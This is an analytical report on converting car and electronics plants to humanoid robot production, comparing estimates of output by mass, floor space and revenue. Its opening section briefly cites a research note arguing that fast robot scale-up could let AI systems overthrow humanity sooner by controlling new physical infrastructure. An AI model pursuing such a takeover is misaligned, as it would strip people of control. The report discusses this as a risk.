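# Converting car and electronics plants to robot production: could it close the gap between human-level AI and a robot workforce in a few years?

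## The argument and the industries it starts from

Converting car and electronics plants to make robots is a proposed shortcut from advanced AI to an economy in which machines do most of the physical work. A company can copy an AI system onto thousands of computers in hours, but someone has to machine, wire and assemble every robot. Several forecasters think that if AI could do all the cognitive work that people do and also control robot bodies well, it would take only a few years to build enough robots to matter, because most of the factories already exist and could switch from cars to robots.

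In this debate, human-level AI means AI that can do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost. Superintelligence means AI well beyond the best people. The lag is the time from the arrival of human-level AI until robots can do most of industry's physical work. Conversion, or retooling, means changing an existing plant from one product to another by removing, adapting or replacing its equipment. The alternative is a greenfield plant, a factory on a new site. Most estimates count robots in humanoids, which are roughly human-sized robots with arms, hands and legs, although forecasters use them largely as a convenient unit.

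Until there is a robot workforce, AI systems would still depend on human labor for mining, building and repair. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on robot factories that build more robot factories, argues that if this process is fast, a country that leads in AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive economic and military advantage. AI systems could also overthrow humanity sooner, it argues, because many ways of taking over involve controlling new physical infrastructure.

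Billions of people do physical work, and matching their hours would take hundreds of millions of robots. A robot that runs all 168 hours of the week works about four times as long as a person on a 40-hour week, so 250 million robots as capable as people could match the hours of roughly a billion workers. The actual number would be higher, because robots need time for charging and repair.

### The premises

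The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Robots and cars consist of much the same things: metal structures, electric motors, gears, batteries, wiring, sensors and computers.
2. Car and electronics plants are large enough. A humanoid weighs far less than a car, so even an inefficient changeover would yield a great many robots.
3. Manufacturers can convert these plants in months or a few years, as American carmakers did when they turned to military production in the Second World War.
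4. The suppliers of parts can follow at a similar pace.
5. AI direction makes all of this faster than in the past, because AI can plan the work and guide inexperienced people through it step by step.
6. So the lag is a few years.

Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-run effects of AI, made this case in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. Benjamin Todd gave a shorter version in *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025) and asked readers who knew manufacturing how feasible it was. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligent AI directs the conversion. Denain and Rivière (2026), at the research group Epoch AI, examined production in more detail in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, using data on factory building times and the supply of parts. They assumed that ordinary engineers,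 managers and workers run everything, and mostly set aside robots that help to build robots. Their figures are therefore useful for assessing conversion and suppliers, but offer little evidence of how much AI direction would add.

All of these writers make the large assumption that capable robot control will exist, and ask only about production. Todd compares the dexterity of today's robots to a toddler's. Shulman expects control to improve quickly once AI has automated software research, because AI could then operate many cars and robots in parallel and learn from the data. Forethought expects physical tasks to be automated later than cognitive ones, partly because data on physical work is expensive to gather. If production takes three years, a robot workforce would follow human-level AI by three years only if good control arrives at the same time as the AI. If control comes later, the lag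 grows, unless manufacturers convert their plants before they have robots worth making.

The writers also assume that there would be demand for the robots. Denain and Rivière suppose that useful robots would attract so much money that capital would hardly constrain production. Todd is more cautious, saying that institutions may require robots to be safer than people in some jobs and that a public backlash could keep them out of others.

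The premises about plants and about suppliers need each other, because a factory cannot ship a robot that lacks a gearbox. Let *A* be the number of robots that the converted plants could assemble in a year, *S*ᵢ the yearly supply of part *i* available for robots, and *n*ᵢ the number of those parts in each robot. Leaving stocks aside, yearly output is then at most

*R* = min(*A*, *S*₁/*n*₁, *S*₂/*n*₂, …).

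The size of the car industry is evidence that *A* could be very large, but it doesn't settle *R* until someone shows that supply of the scarcest part can keep up. AI direction doesn't settle *R* either, because it raises output only where it eases the tightest limit.

### The parts of a humanoid

*Humanoid Robots 2026* (2026), a market study by the consultancy Roland Berger, divides a humanoid into a skeleton, actuators, hands, a perception system, computing and an energy system. The comparison with cars works well for several of these. Frames and covers come from casting, machining and moulding, which the car industry does in huge volumes. The battery is small by car standards. Todd gives the power draw of Optimus, Tesla's humanoid, as about 0.3 kilowatts, so an eight-hour shift would take 2.4 kilowatt-hours, or 4% of a 60-kilowatt-hour electric car battery. Cameras pose no problem either,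 since Denain and Rivière put world output at 7 billion a year.

The comparison is weaker for a robot's joints. An actuator moves a joint and usually consists of a motor, a reducer or screw, a sensor and a controller. Electric motors spin fast but with little torque, or turning force, so a reducer, which is a precision gearbox, lowers the speed and raises the torque. With a 100-to-1 reducer, a motor that turns 3,000 times a minute with 0.5 newton-metres of torque will move a joint at 30 turns a minute with 50 newton-metres, minus losses to friction.

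Humanoids use three main types of reducer:

- **Planetary gearboxes** have small gears that circle a central gear inside a toothed ring. They suit load-bearing joints such as the thighs.
- **Cycloidal reducers**, common in elbows, have a lobed disc that wobbles around inside a ring of pins.
- **Strain wave gears** are compact enough for wrists and fingers. A rotating oval plug presses a thin, flexible toothed cup against a rigid ring that has two more teeth than the cup, and each full turn of the plug shifts the cup by only those two teeth.

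According to Denain and Rivière, a humanoid typically contains 20 to 40 reducers, depending on the design. Cars have gears too, but a robot's arm tolerates less looseness than a car's transmission. A tenth of a degree of play in the shoulder lets a hand 70 centimetres away move by more than a millimetre.

In joints that work better with a straight push than with a twist, the motor turns a threaded shaft and a nut travels along it. In a planetary roller screw, small threaded rollers between the shaft and the nut spread the load, which helps in a leg that takes an impact at every step. Encoders measure the joint's angle, and torque sensors measure the force on it. Many times a second, a motion controller compares these readings with the intended movement and corrects the motor.

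Hands need many small actuators in very little space. Shulman thought hands were probably the scarcest thing a robot needs, partly because makers produce few good hands when software can't use them, which keeps the price high. Better control software would create the demand that justifies larger production runs. Denain and Rivière expect early demand for robots to come from logistics, warehousing and light manufacturing, where robots can manage with less dexterity.

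Cost is a rough measure of how far humanoids still are from cars as products. According to *More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Bank of America estimated that the parts of a Chinese-made humanoid cost $35,000 in 2025 and expects them to cost less than $17,000 by 2030. For $35,000, a buyer could get an ordinary new car, which weighs many times as much. Humanoid parts are expensive partly because production runs are short, and larger runs should lower the cost. But using similar materials does not make robots and cars equally easy to produce.

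### Inside a car plant, and behind it

A typical car plant has four main departments, called shops. In the stamping shop, presses force sheet steel or aluminium between heavy shaped tools called dies, and each set of dies makes specific panels for a particular model. In the body shop, fixtures hold the panels while hundreds of robot arms weld them into a shell. The paint shop cleans the shell, dips it in a rustproofing bath, sprays it and bakes it in long ovens. In final assembly, where people still do most of the work, the painted body moves down a line and gets its wiring, dashboard, glass, seats, wheels and drive system. A busy plant finishes about one car a minute.

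Robot production could take over a car plant's building, power supply, loading docks, assembly hall and workforce, which is used to building complicated machines at a steady pace. Denain and Rivière therefore treat car assembly as mechanically closer to humanoid assembly than most other factory work is. The presses, welding lines and paint ovens, which account for much of a carmaker's investment, would be far less useful, because a humanoid has no large welded shell and does not need a rustproofing bath big enough for a car. Electronics plants specialize in circuit boards and small, dense assemblies, so their work is closer to making a robot's sensors, computer and perhaps its hands.

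The car industry sorts its suppliers into tiers. Tier 1 companies such as Bosch, Denso and Magna sell complete systems, like brakes or seats, directly to carmakers. Tier 2 companies make components for those systems, such as bearings, small motors and circuit boards. Tier 3 companies provide castings, magnets, processed metals and other basic inputs. A company can belong to several tiers, and a single Tier 2 plant may serve many carmakers.

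The car industry's share of the economy depends on whether its suppliers are counted. The International Energy Agency puts the world car market at about $2.9 trillion a year, or between 2% and 3% of world GDP. The industry's own value added, which excludes what it buys from other sectors, is only about 1%. In the European Union, every €1 million of motor vehicle sales in 2022 was associated with another €1.4 million of output elsewhere in the economy. Converting the car industry therefore means redirecting a lot of production that carmakers don't own. Some parts a humanoid needs, such as precision reducers, come largely from outside that network, from specialists that built their business supplying makers of industrial robot arms.

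### Present output

The robot industry already makes tens of millions of machines a year, nearly all of them simple. Denain and Rivière estimate output in 2025 as follows:

| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Main uses or sources of demand |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | research and marketing |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | about 81,000 | inspection, security, surveillance |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | electronics and car factories |
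| Drones | about 16 million | various, with a recent surge in military demand |
| Wheeled robots | about 33 million | mostly vacuum cleaning |

The International Federation of Robotics has a newer count for robot arms. Its *Press Releases* (2026) report that factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before, and that 5 million are now in use.

Counts of humanoids for 2025 vary. The research firm Omdia counted just over 13,000 (reported in Fortune, 2026), and the market researcher IDC counted about 18,000 (cited in CGTN, 2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* matches the figure from Denain and Rivière. Many of these machines are smaller than a person. IDC credits AgiBot, the Chinese company at the top of its ranking, with roughly 5,200 humanoids, of which only 1,300 were full-size.

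Output has grown quickly since. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. IDC's figures, in TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026), imply a world total of about 24,000 for the same months. Another 16,000 shipped in the third quarter, bringing Counterpoint's total for the year past 38,000, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). Counterpoint's projection of more than 50,000 for the whole year now looks likely to be met. Bank of America's March projection of 90,000 looks doubtful, because makers would have to ship about 52,000 in the last quarter, more than three times as many as in the third.

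Few of these robots do industrial work. In the first half of 2026, more than 60% went to entertainment, research and the production of training data, according to Counterpoint. Manufacturing took 13% and warehousing and logistics 5%, together about 4,000 machines. Denain and Rivière hesitate to project the growth rate forward because sales for stage shows and laboratories are little evidence of demand for robot workers. The makers have at least begun to learn volume production. AgiBot had built a total of 20,000 humanoids by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). The company describes supply chains, quality control and maintenance as separate challenges from building a working prototype.

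*Auto industry growth shifted east in 2025 amid global repositioning*, from OICA, the international association of vehicle manufacturers, reports that 96.4 million motor vehicles were made in 2025, including trucks and buses. At that rate, the industry makes as many vehicles in about an hour and a half as there were humanoids made in the whole year. Passenger cars alone came to 78.7 million, according to figures from the European carmakers' association published by EUROMETAL. Todd's round number of 90 million lies between these two totals, while Shulman spoke of more than 60 million.

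The plants are also unevenly spread across countries. China made 34.5 million vehicles in 2025, or 36% of the world total, and in the first half of 2026 it shipped more than three quarters of the world's humanoids. The United States made 10.2 million vehicles, so converting only American plants would mean starting from about a tenth of world capacity.

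## How car output is turned into a number of robots

Shulman and Todd both estimate robot output by dividing the total mass of the cars made in a year by the mass of a robot. In the interview with Patel, Shulman started from more than 60 million cars a year and said that a similar mass of machines would be enough for a billion human-size robots. He didn't give the masses, but 60 million cars of 1,500 kilograms each have the same total mass as a billion robots of 90 kilograms each.

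Todd sets out the steps:

1. 90 million vehicles a year × 1,500 kg = 135 billion kg.
2. 135 billion kg ÷ 80 kg per robot = 1.69 billion robots.
3. 1.69 billion × 50% = 0.84 billion, which he rounds to a billion.

Todd's 50% conversion efficiency means that a converted car plant could produce half as much mass in robots each year as it did in cars. He doesn't derive this figure from any real plant. Shulman's equal mass corresponds to an efficiency of 100%.

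The result is an estimate of *A*, the number of robots that converted plants could assemble in a year. With *s* for the share of plants converted, *V* for vehicles made per year, *M* for the mass of a vehicle, *m* for the mass of a robot and *e* for the conversion efficiency,

*A* = *s* × *V* × *M* × *e* ÷ *m*.

Doubling any of the first four inputs doubles the result, and doubling the robot's mass halves it. With Todd's numbers, the industry could build about 9.4 robots in place of each car.

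The number of vehicles matters little. OICA's count of 96.4 million for 2025 raises Todd's result to 0.90 billion. Leaving out trucks, vans and buses lowers it. In the first nine months of 2025, according to the OICA breakdown in UNN's *Global car production grew by 4% in 2025*, 50.2 million of the 68.7 million vehicles made were passenger cars. That is a pace of about 67 million a year, close to Shulman's starting point, and would give 0.63 billion robots. (The higher count of 78.7 million passenger cars for the year probably includes vehicles that OICA classes as light commercial.)

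The robot's mass matters somewhat more. Smartotics' *Global Robotics Daily* (2026) lists the third generation of Optimus at 57 kilograms, which would raise Todd's result to 1.18 billion robots, while a sturdier 100-kilogram machine would lower it to 0.68 billion. In estimating costs, Todd says that a humanoid uses about 10% of the materials of a car, which is not quite consistent with his figure of 80 kilograms, about 5% of a 1,500-kilogram car. At 10%, the plants could make 0.45 billion robots.

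The other two inputs, the efficiency and the share of plants converted, could change the number of robots by a factor of ten or more. One reader told Todd that he shouldn't assume every car factory would be converted, since people would still want cars, and would want them more as production fell. Todd replied that half the factories would still make half a billion robots a year. He is right that this doesn't change the order of magnitude, but converting half the factories would also halve the world's supply of new cars, unless many of the converted plants were idle anyway.

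### Idle plants

Estimates of China's idle car-making capacity range from about 12.5 million to 28 million vehicles a year. According to TechCentral's *China's car factories run cold as price war masks deep overcapacity* (2025), the country could make 55.5 million vehicles a year but used only 49.5% of that capacity in 2024, leaving about 28 million vehicles' worth idle. The consultancy AlixPartners, cited in The Daily Star's *China's carmakers are heading for a crash*, put total capacity at 55.6 million. Internet Info Agency (2026) gives a lower figure for what it calls actual capacity, 47.5 million vehicles in 2025, against sales of around 35 million, which leaves about 12.5 million idle.

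Official statistics support the lower estimate. MarkLines' *China's automotive manufacturing capacity utilization rate reaches 70.8% in Q2 2026* (2026) takes its rate from the National Bureau of Statistics. If 70.8% also held for 2025, when China made 34.5 million vehicles, total capacity would be 49 million vehicles, with about 14 million idle. By this measure, carmakers use only slightly less of their capacity than Chinese manufacturers in general, which ran at 73.5% according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Industrial Capacity Utilization Rate in the Second Quarter of 2026* (2026). The bureau surveys only companies above a certain size, so it probably misses some plants that have closed or never started production. Those plants may be the easiest to take over, but they may also have lost their workers and some of their equipment.

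At Todd's 9.4 robots per car, China's idle capacity could make 120 million to 260 million robots a year without reducing car production. This is the best reason to take "hundreds of millions" seriously without assuming that the world gives up cars. But the 9.4 figure assumes 50% efficiency, and at 5% the same plants would make only 12 million to 26 million robots a year.

An average utilization rate also doesn't show how the slack is spread across plants. If every plant ran at 70%, carmakers would have to move production between plants to empty any of them. In practice the slack is uneven. Oman Observer's *China is sending its world-beating auto industry into a tailspin* describes it as especially acute in plants that make petrol cars, demand for which collapsed as the government promoted electric cars. S&P Global China Ratings (2026) also reports falling use of petrol-car lines. However,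 some lines can build both petrol and electric cars, according to Huxiu's *中国汽车工业即将迈入新一轮出清期* (2026), an analysis of the industry's coming shakeout, and a carmaker can keep such a line half busy for years.

More plants should become available. Huxiu puts utilization at 83% in 2017 and notes that Chinese carmakers have planned full factories abroad with a capacity of nearly 7 million vehicles, which will replace some production at home. It also says that weaker brands used to hold on until they ran out of cash, but that since 2025 some have sold their assets while they can still get a fair price. Caixin Global's *Deepening Profit Squeeze Strains Chinese Automakers* (2026) reports that car sales in China fell by more than 20% in the first quarter of 2026 and that margins were 2.9%, so a carmaker would lose little profit by switching a weak plant to another product.

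So far, few have done so. FAZ's *China's car industry is crashing at Home* reports that domestic sales have plunged but that the shakeout in the state-supported industry hasn't begun. The Daily Star also reports that politics keeps surplus factories open. A robot maker that kept the workers on might meet less resistance than a carmaker that wanted to close the plant.

Tesla also had idle capacity. The line it removed to make room for Optimus could build 100,000 cars a year, but Tesla had recently sold only about 30,000 of those cars a year, according to Digital Today (2026).

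### A kilogram of car and a kilogram of robot

Much of a car is stamped steel, glass and castings. A press can turn several kilograms of sheet metal into a door panel in a few strokes. A humanoid has dozens of joints in a twentieth of the mass, and manufacturers have to cut, grind, assemble and test the gears or screws in each one. Noqta (2026) reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, cited roughly 10,000 unique parts in an Optimus. That is about 175 per kilogram for a 57-kilogram robot. At that ratio, a 1,500-kilogram car would have more than 260,000 unique parts, far more than any car has.

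Readers raised this when Todd shared the estimate on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI. In the comments on *Once robots can do physical jobs*, one reader accepted kilograms as the measure but asked for a large adjustment, because a robot has more distinct motors and joints than a whole car. Another said that the higher density of parts would require more machine time and probably slow production "a bunch". A third suggested adjusting the calculation by assuming that robot materials need perhaps twice as much processing per kilogram as car materials, with some needing about the same and a small fraction needing ten times as much.

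That suggestion gives a rough formula for the conversion efficiency. Suppose that a fraction *f* of the robot's mass needs *k* times as much processing as the same mass of car, that the rest needs the same, and that the plant's total processing capacity stays fixed. Then

*e* = 1 ÷ (1 − *f* + *kf*).

If a tenth of the mass needs ten times the processing, the efficiency is 53%, almost exactly Todd's figure. If the fraction is three tenths, the efficiency falls to 27%, and if it is half, to 18%, which would reduce Todd's total to about 310 million robots. The fraction is probably well above a tenth for a machine made largely of actuators, although actuators also contain simple parts such as housings. The formula also overstates the efficiency by treating processing capacity as interchangeable, since spare time on a stamping press can't be used to grind gears.

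Todd replied that a factor of two for processing seemed reasonable and that he should have included it. The 50% in his article may already be this correction, since he says he often updates his articles, but this is unclear. If the factor is in addition to the 50%, the efficiency is 25% and the total is 420 million robots. Todd added that his estimates were only meant to be right to an order of magnitude, and that some considerations would raise the total. Many robots will weigh less than 100 kilograms, some won't be humanoid, and lighter parts are apparently easier to work with.

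Lighter parts are easier to lift and move, but they don't necessarily save machine time. One LessWrong commenter, estimating how fast small robots could reproduce themselves, claimed that most manufacturing processes get *N* times faster when everything is *N* times smaller. Even if that is true, the time per kilogram increases. A part with half the length, width and thickness has an eighth of the mass, so a machine that finishes it in half the time needs four times as long per kilogram. Smaller machines would take up less space and could make up for this, but a car plant would have to buy them.

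Other commenters thought the objectors exaggerated the difference. One argued that cars and humanoids need similar tolerances as well as similar components. Neither product needs a clean room or exotic materials, and the robot doesn't need a gigapress, the machine Tesla uses to cast large sections of a car body in one piece. These points are good evidence that a car company can learn to make humanoids, but weaker evidence about how many it could make in an existing plant. For example, the conversion can't reuse the gigapress, which is very expensive.

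The harshest criticism came from a reader of Todd's newsletter, who thought cars were the wrong comparison. The reader instead compared humanoids to surgical robots and the chambers inside chipmaking equipment, precise machines that cost around $3 million each and that people largely build by hand, and predicted that moving humanoids from the laboratory to volume production would take 20 years. That already looks too pessimistic, because humanoid makers ship tens of thousands of machines a year, and the parts of each one cost tens of thousands of dollars. The reader's point about calibration was better. Each finished robot needs time on a test stand while a person or program checks and adjusts all of its joints together. That time depends on the number of joints rather than the robot's weight, so a calculation in kilograms leaves it out.

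### Counting by floor space

Another way to estimate capacity is by factory floor space. Denain and Rivière estimate that a factory could make about 0.09 humanoids per square foot a year, against about 0.1 vehicles for a car plant. At that density, they calculate, making 10 million humanoids a year would take around 110 million square feet. They don't extend this to the whole car industry, but at 0.1 vehicles per square foot, making 90 million vehicles a year takes about 900 million square feet, and the same space would produce 81 million robots. That is 0.9 robots per car, a tenth of Todd's ratio.

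The robot side of this comparison comes from one small factory, RoboFab in Salem, Oregon, where Agility Robotics makes a two-legged robot called Digit. The company's announcement, *Opening RoboFab* (2023), gives the factory's size as 70,000 square feet and its potential output as hundreds of robots in the first year, growing to more than 10,000 a year. Denain and Rivière guessed that this target was somewhat too high and used 60% of it. Dividing 6,000 robots by 70,000 square feet gives their figure of 0.09 robots per square foot a year. They put RoboFab's actual output at only 150 to 500 robots a year. If all car plants made no more robots per square foot than that, their total output would be between 2 million and 6 million robots a year.

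Actual output is a poor guide to what the building could produce, because a company with few orders has no reason to use it fully. 1X, which makes a household humanoid called NEO, has a more ambitious target for its 58,000-square-foot plant in Hayward, California. *NEO Factory* (1X, 2026) says the plant is ramping up toward 10,000 robots a year. That would be 0.17 per square foot, even though 1X also makes its own motors, batteries and hands there. At that density, all car plants together would produce 155 million robots a year. However, another passage on the page gives 10,000 as the combined figure for Hayward and a second site in San Carlos, which would make the density lower.

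This is also a target. By the end of April 2026, 1X had made 17,000 motors in Hayward. A NEO hand has 22 degrees of freedom, or independent movements, and 1X says it installs motors to drive each one. If each movement needs one motor, 17,000 would have been enough for the hands of fewer than 400 robots.

A mature plant may be able to do much better than either target. At 0.09 robots per square foot a year, each robot takes up 11 square feet of factory for a year. If an unfinished robot needs 100 square feet, including its share of the aisles, test stands and parts storage, it spends about 40 days in the building. Robot makers have barely started to cut waiting time from production, which car makers have been doing for a century. Tesla is planning for a far higher density in Texas. *Tesla Targets Production Of 10 Million Optimus Robots Annually* (AutoSpies, 2026) reports that permit documents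 show about 5.2 million square feet of new building space and that the company has a long-term target of 10 million Optimus robots a year. That would be 1.9 robots per square foot a year, about 20 times the density that Denain and Rivière use. Nobody has come near this, and the target may depend on more buildings than the permits cover.

The supply of factory workers is a separate limit. Agility expected to need more than 500 people to make 10,000 robots a year, or one worker for every 20 robots. At that rate, 200 million robots a year would take 10 million workers. Denain and Rivière expect large plants to need far fewer people per robot. They estimate 40,000 to 120,000 workers for 10 million robots. At the top of that range, 200 million robots would take 2.4 million workers.

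### Counting by revenue

Converting by revenue instead of mass at least partly accounts for precision, because precise parts cost more. Shulman put the car industry's revenue at more than $2 trillion a year. If customers spent $2 trillion on robots at $30,000 each, the top of the target price range that Smartotics gives for Optimus, they would get 67 million robots. At $10,000 each, they would get 200 million. With the IEA's newer figure of $2.9 trillion for the car market, the totals are 97 million and 290 million.

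The idea is that car revenue pays for all the labour, materials and equipment behind the cars, including those of suppliers, and that the economy could move these to robots. It therefore makes more sense to divide the revenue by a robot's production cost than by its selling price. Todd expects profit margins of 90% to 99% on the first useful robots, because customers would pay so much for them. A robot that sold for $100,000 with a 90% margin would cost $10,000 to make, so dividing by the price would understate the number of robots the same resources could produce by a factor of ten.

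Shulman anticipated part of the problem with mass when he said that cars are worth somewhat less per kilogram than high-end robots, but at current target prices the difference is about twelvefold. His figures imply an average of about $33,000 per car, or $22 per kilogram. Vernon's *Rapid Construction Techniques* gives Tesla's cost goal for Optimus as $20,000 and its mass as about 75 kilograms, or $267 per kilogram. Shulman's answer was that AI would eliminate most of the wage bill. But that would make cars cheaper too, so the gap would narrow only if robots contain more paid labour per kilogram. It still wouldn't close completely, because better machines and materials also account for some of the difference.

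The more important answer is that robots should get cheaper as production grows. Todd starts from a cost of $100,000 at 10,000 robots a year and assumes a 20% fall with each doubling of production, as happened with solar power. At *N* robots a year, the cost in dollars is then

*c*(*N*) = 100,000 × (*N* ÷ 10,000)^−0.32.

$2 trillion can pay for *N* robots, where *N* × *c*(*N*) equals $2 trillion. This gives about 740 million robots at $2,700 each, close to the tonnage result. But Todd notes that estimates of cost declines in other industries range from 5% to 40% per doubling. At 10%, the same calculation gives only 78 million robots at nearly $26,000 each, so a modest disagreement about how fast costs fall changes the answer almost tenfold. The starting cost matters too. Bank of America estimates that the parts for a Chinese-made humanoid cost $35,000. If that is the starting cost at the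 roughly 16,000 humanoids made in 2025, a 10% fall per doubling gives about 250 million robots, excluding the cost of assembly.

### The yardsticks compared

The table shows each method's result for a full year of production. The first two results are Shulman's and Todd's own, and the rest are calculated from the inputs described above. Every car plant is assumed to convert unless the row is marked otherwise. The last column gives the conversion efficiency each result implies, using Todd's vehicle count and masses except where a row uses different values.

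| Yardstick | Inputs | Robots a year | Conversion efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | Shulman: over 60 million cars, equal mass | about 1 billion | 100% |
| Mass | Todd: 90 million vehicles, 80 kg robot | 840 million | 50% |
| Mass | Todd's inputs, 57 kg robot | 1.18 billion | 50% |
| Mass | Todd's inputs, twice the processing | 420 million | 25% |
| Mass | twice the processing, half the plants | 210 million | 25% |
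| Mass | China's idle capacity only | 120–260 million | 50% |
| Revenue | $2 trillion, cost falls 10–20% per doubling | 78–740 million | 5–44% |
| Revenue | $2 trillion, $10,000 per robot | 200 million | 12% |
| Revenue | $2 trillion, $30,000 per robot | 67 million | 4% |
| Floor space | 1X's target density | 155 million | 9% |
| Floor space | Denain and Rivière's density | 81 million | 5% |
| Floor space | RoboFab's actual output | 2–6 million | 0.1–0.4% |

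The original tonnage results are more than ten times the results for floor space at 0.09 robots per square foot and for revenue at $30,000 per robot. Most of the difference comes from how each method accounts for a robot's small size. A robot has a twentieth of a car's mass, so under the tonnage method the capacity to build one car becomes the capacity to build twenty robots. Under the other two methods it becomes about one robot, because a robot currently needs about as much factory floor space as a car and, at $30,000, is assumed to use about as many resources as an average car. The floor-space and revenue results are similar mostly by coincidence, since one is based on a small factory's target and the other on a price that Tesla hopes to reach.

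The methods also cover different parts of the industry. A car's mass includes tyres, seats, glass and other parts that carmakers buy, so Shulman and Todd implicitly assume that suppliers convert too. Revenue also includes the value of these parts, so using it requires the same assumption. Floor space covers only the carmakers' own plants, and a converted plant could fill that space with robot production only if other companies supplied the parts. The current supply of reducers would limit production to far below all but the lowest of these totals.

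The three methods also don't specify how much of the old plant is reused. A company that keeps only the building and installs new machines might reach a high output per square foot, but the supply of machines would then limit production, and the size of the car industry would be weaker evidence of how many robots could be built. Tesla's Fremont plan is the closest thing to a test. Fortune (2026) reports a target of 1 million robots a year in the space where Tesla could build 100,000 cars, a ratio of 10 to 1, which is close to Todd's. However, Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) still listed the robot lines as under construction.

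To make 200 million robots a year, the low end of "hundreds of millions", the world's car plants would have to average 2.2 robots for every car they now make. They would need a conversion efficiency of 12% and a density of 0.22 robots per square foot, which is above 1X's target. If spending stays at $2 trillion, each robot would have to cost about $10,000. If only half the plants convert, the required efficiency and density double, and the cost has to fall to $5,000 unless total spending on cars and robots rises. None of this looks physically impossible, and robots that could replace human workers would probably attract much more money than cars do. But no humanoid factory has yet demonstrated even 0.22 robots per square foot.

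## What electronics plants could add

If their output is converted to robots by mass, electronics plants would add almost nothing, since a phone weighs about 0.2 kilograms. They could still help because the industry makes its products in enormous numbers, replaces them with new models every year, and has suppliers for many of the parts in a robot's head and hands.

### The mass of phones, laptops and appliances

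The market researcher Canalys counted 1.22 billion smartphones shipped in 2024, a figure quoted in a Chinese broker's note on Lens Technology, a company that makes glass and metal parts for phones and also assembles devices. Sales have since weakened. Lens's half-year report, 蓝思科技's *2026 年半年度报告* (2026), cites IDC figures that show shipments down 4.1% on the year before in the first quarter of 2026 and 6.7% in the second. A round 1.2 billion is close enough for the tonnage rule:

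1. 1.2 billion phones × 0.2 kg = 0.24 billion kg.
2. 0.24 billion kg ÷ 80 kg per robot = 3 million robots.

That figure assumes a conversion efficiency of 100%. At the 50% that Todd uses, the total is 1.5 million. The vehicles in his calculation weigh more than 500 times as much as all these phones combined.

Laptops would add little. If factories make 200 million a year at 2 kilograms each, their total mass is 0.4 billion kilograms, enough for 5 million robots. Large appliances weigh far more. If factories make roughly 500 million refrigerators, washing machines and air conditioners a year at 50 kilograms each, the total is 25 billion kilograms, enough for about 310 million robots before any allowance for efficiency.

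This rule counts one refrigerator as 250 phones, even though much of a refrigerator is sheet steel, plastic and foam, while Lens machines metal phone parts to within about 0.03 millimetres, according to the broker's note. An appliance plant may be the better place to make a robot's covers, and some appliance makers also produce their own motors. But phone plants are better suited to making hands, sensors and electronics, so the tonnage rule ranks the plants in the wrong order for those parts.

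### What mass leaves out

The industry makes 1.2 billion phones a year, each containing circuit boards, a battery, a tiny vibration motor and usually several camera modules. A humanoid is more like a few dozen small assemblies on a frame than like one very heavy phone. If each joint took as much assembly work as a phone, and a robot had 40 joints, the people who assemble the world's phones could assemble 30 million robots a year, ten times the estimate based on tonnage. If each joint took five times as much work, they could assemble 6 million.

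Phone makers also change their products every year, so they often refit their factory lines. Some of the equipment can do a new job with little more than new software. Foxconn, the largest assembler of iPhones, took robots that had fitted the home button on older models and reprogrammed them to install microchips, according to The Economist's *Manufacturing's 'ChatGPT moment' has arrived*. Lens's management told investors on an August 2026 call that it aims to recover its spending on new projects within two years. A company that expects to earn its money back that quickly has less to lose by replacing a line than a carmaker whose presses and paint shop have to last through several models.

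However, this quick changeover follows long preparation. On the same call, Lens said that it usually joins a customer's project several years before launch to help choose materials, check that the design can be manufactured and develop the production process. An electronics plant could therefore switch quickly to a robot only once its design and production process were settled, which would take years unless AI shortened that work.

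### How many robots an iPhone plant could make

In 2024, one commentator estimated that a factory the size of a large iPhone plant could make about 2 million robots a year. At that rate, making a billion robots a year would take 500 such factories. The commentator based the estimate on the floor space of Tesla's car plant in Fremont, California, and so implicitly assumed that a robot needs about as much factory floor as a car.

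At Denain and Rivière's density of 0.09 robots per square foot per year, making 2 million robots a year would take about 22 million square feet, or four plants the size of Tesla's factory in Texas. At 1X's target density, it would take 12 million. An estimate for a particular site also depends on which area it uses. Using the land area of a large phone campus would overstate its capacity by counting dormitories and roads, but understate it by leaving out the upper floors of many workshops.

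The number of workers needed doesn't rule out the estimate either. At Agility's planned ratio of one worker for every 20 robots a year, making 2 million robots a year would take 100,000 workers, and the largest iPhone plants employ more than that in their busy season. Denain and Rivière's ratios imply only 8,000 to 24,000 workers.

The number of plants is the weaker part of the estimate, because the phone industry has far fewer than 500 plants of this size. If a large plant makes 100 million phones a year, 12 could make all the world's phones. At 2 million robots each, those 12 plants would produce 24 million robots a year. That is eight times the tonnage result, and similar to what China's idle car plants could make at 5% efficiency. The other 488 plants would have to come from other industries or be built.

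### The humanoids that electronics companies have built

Contract manufacturers, which build products for other companies' brands, may already assemble a large share of the world's humanoids. In November 2025, Lens expected to ship more than 3,000 humanoids and 10,000 four-legged robots that year, according to GMT8 Press' *Blue Think Technology* (2025; the title is a literal translation of Lens's Chinese name). In December, Luxshare, which also assembles products for Apple, told investors that it expected to ship 3,000 humanoids in 2025, all to outside customers. If both forecasts were right, the two companies assembled more than a third of the roughly 16,000 humanoids made that year. The usual totals already include these robots, because the brands that sell them count them. Lens's partners include AgiBot, the largest brand.

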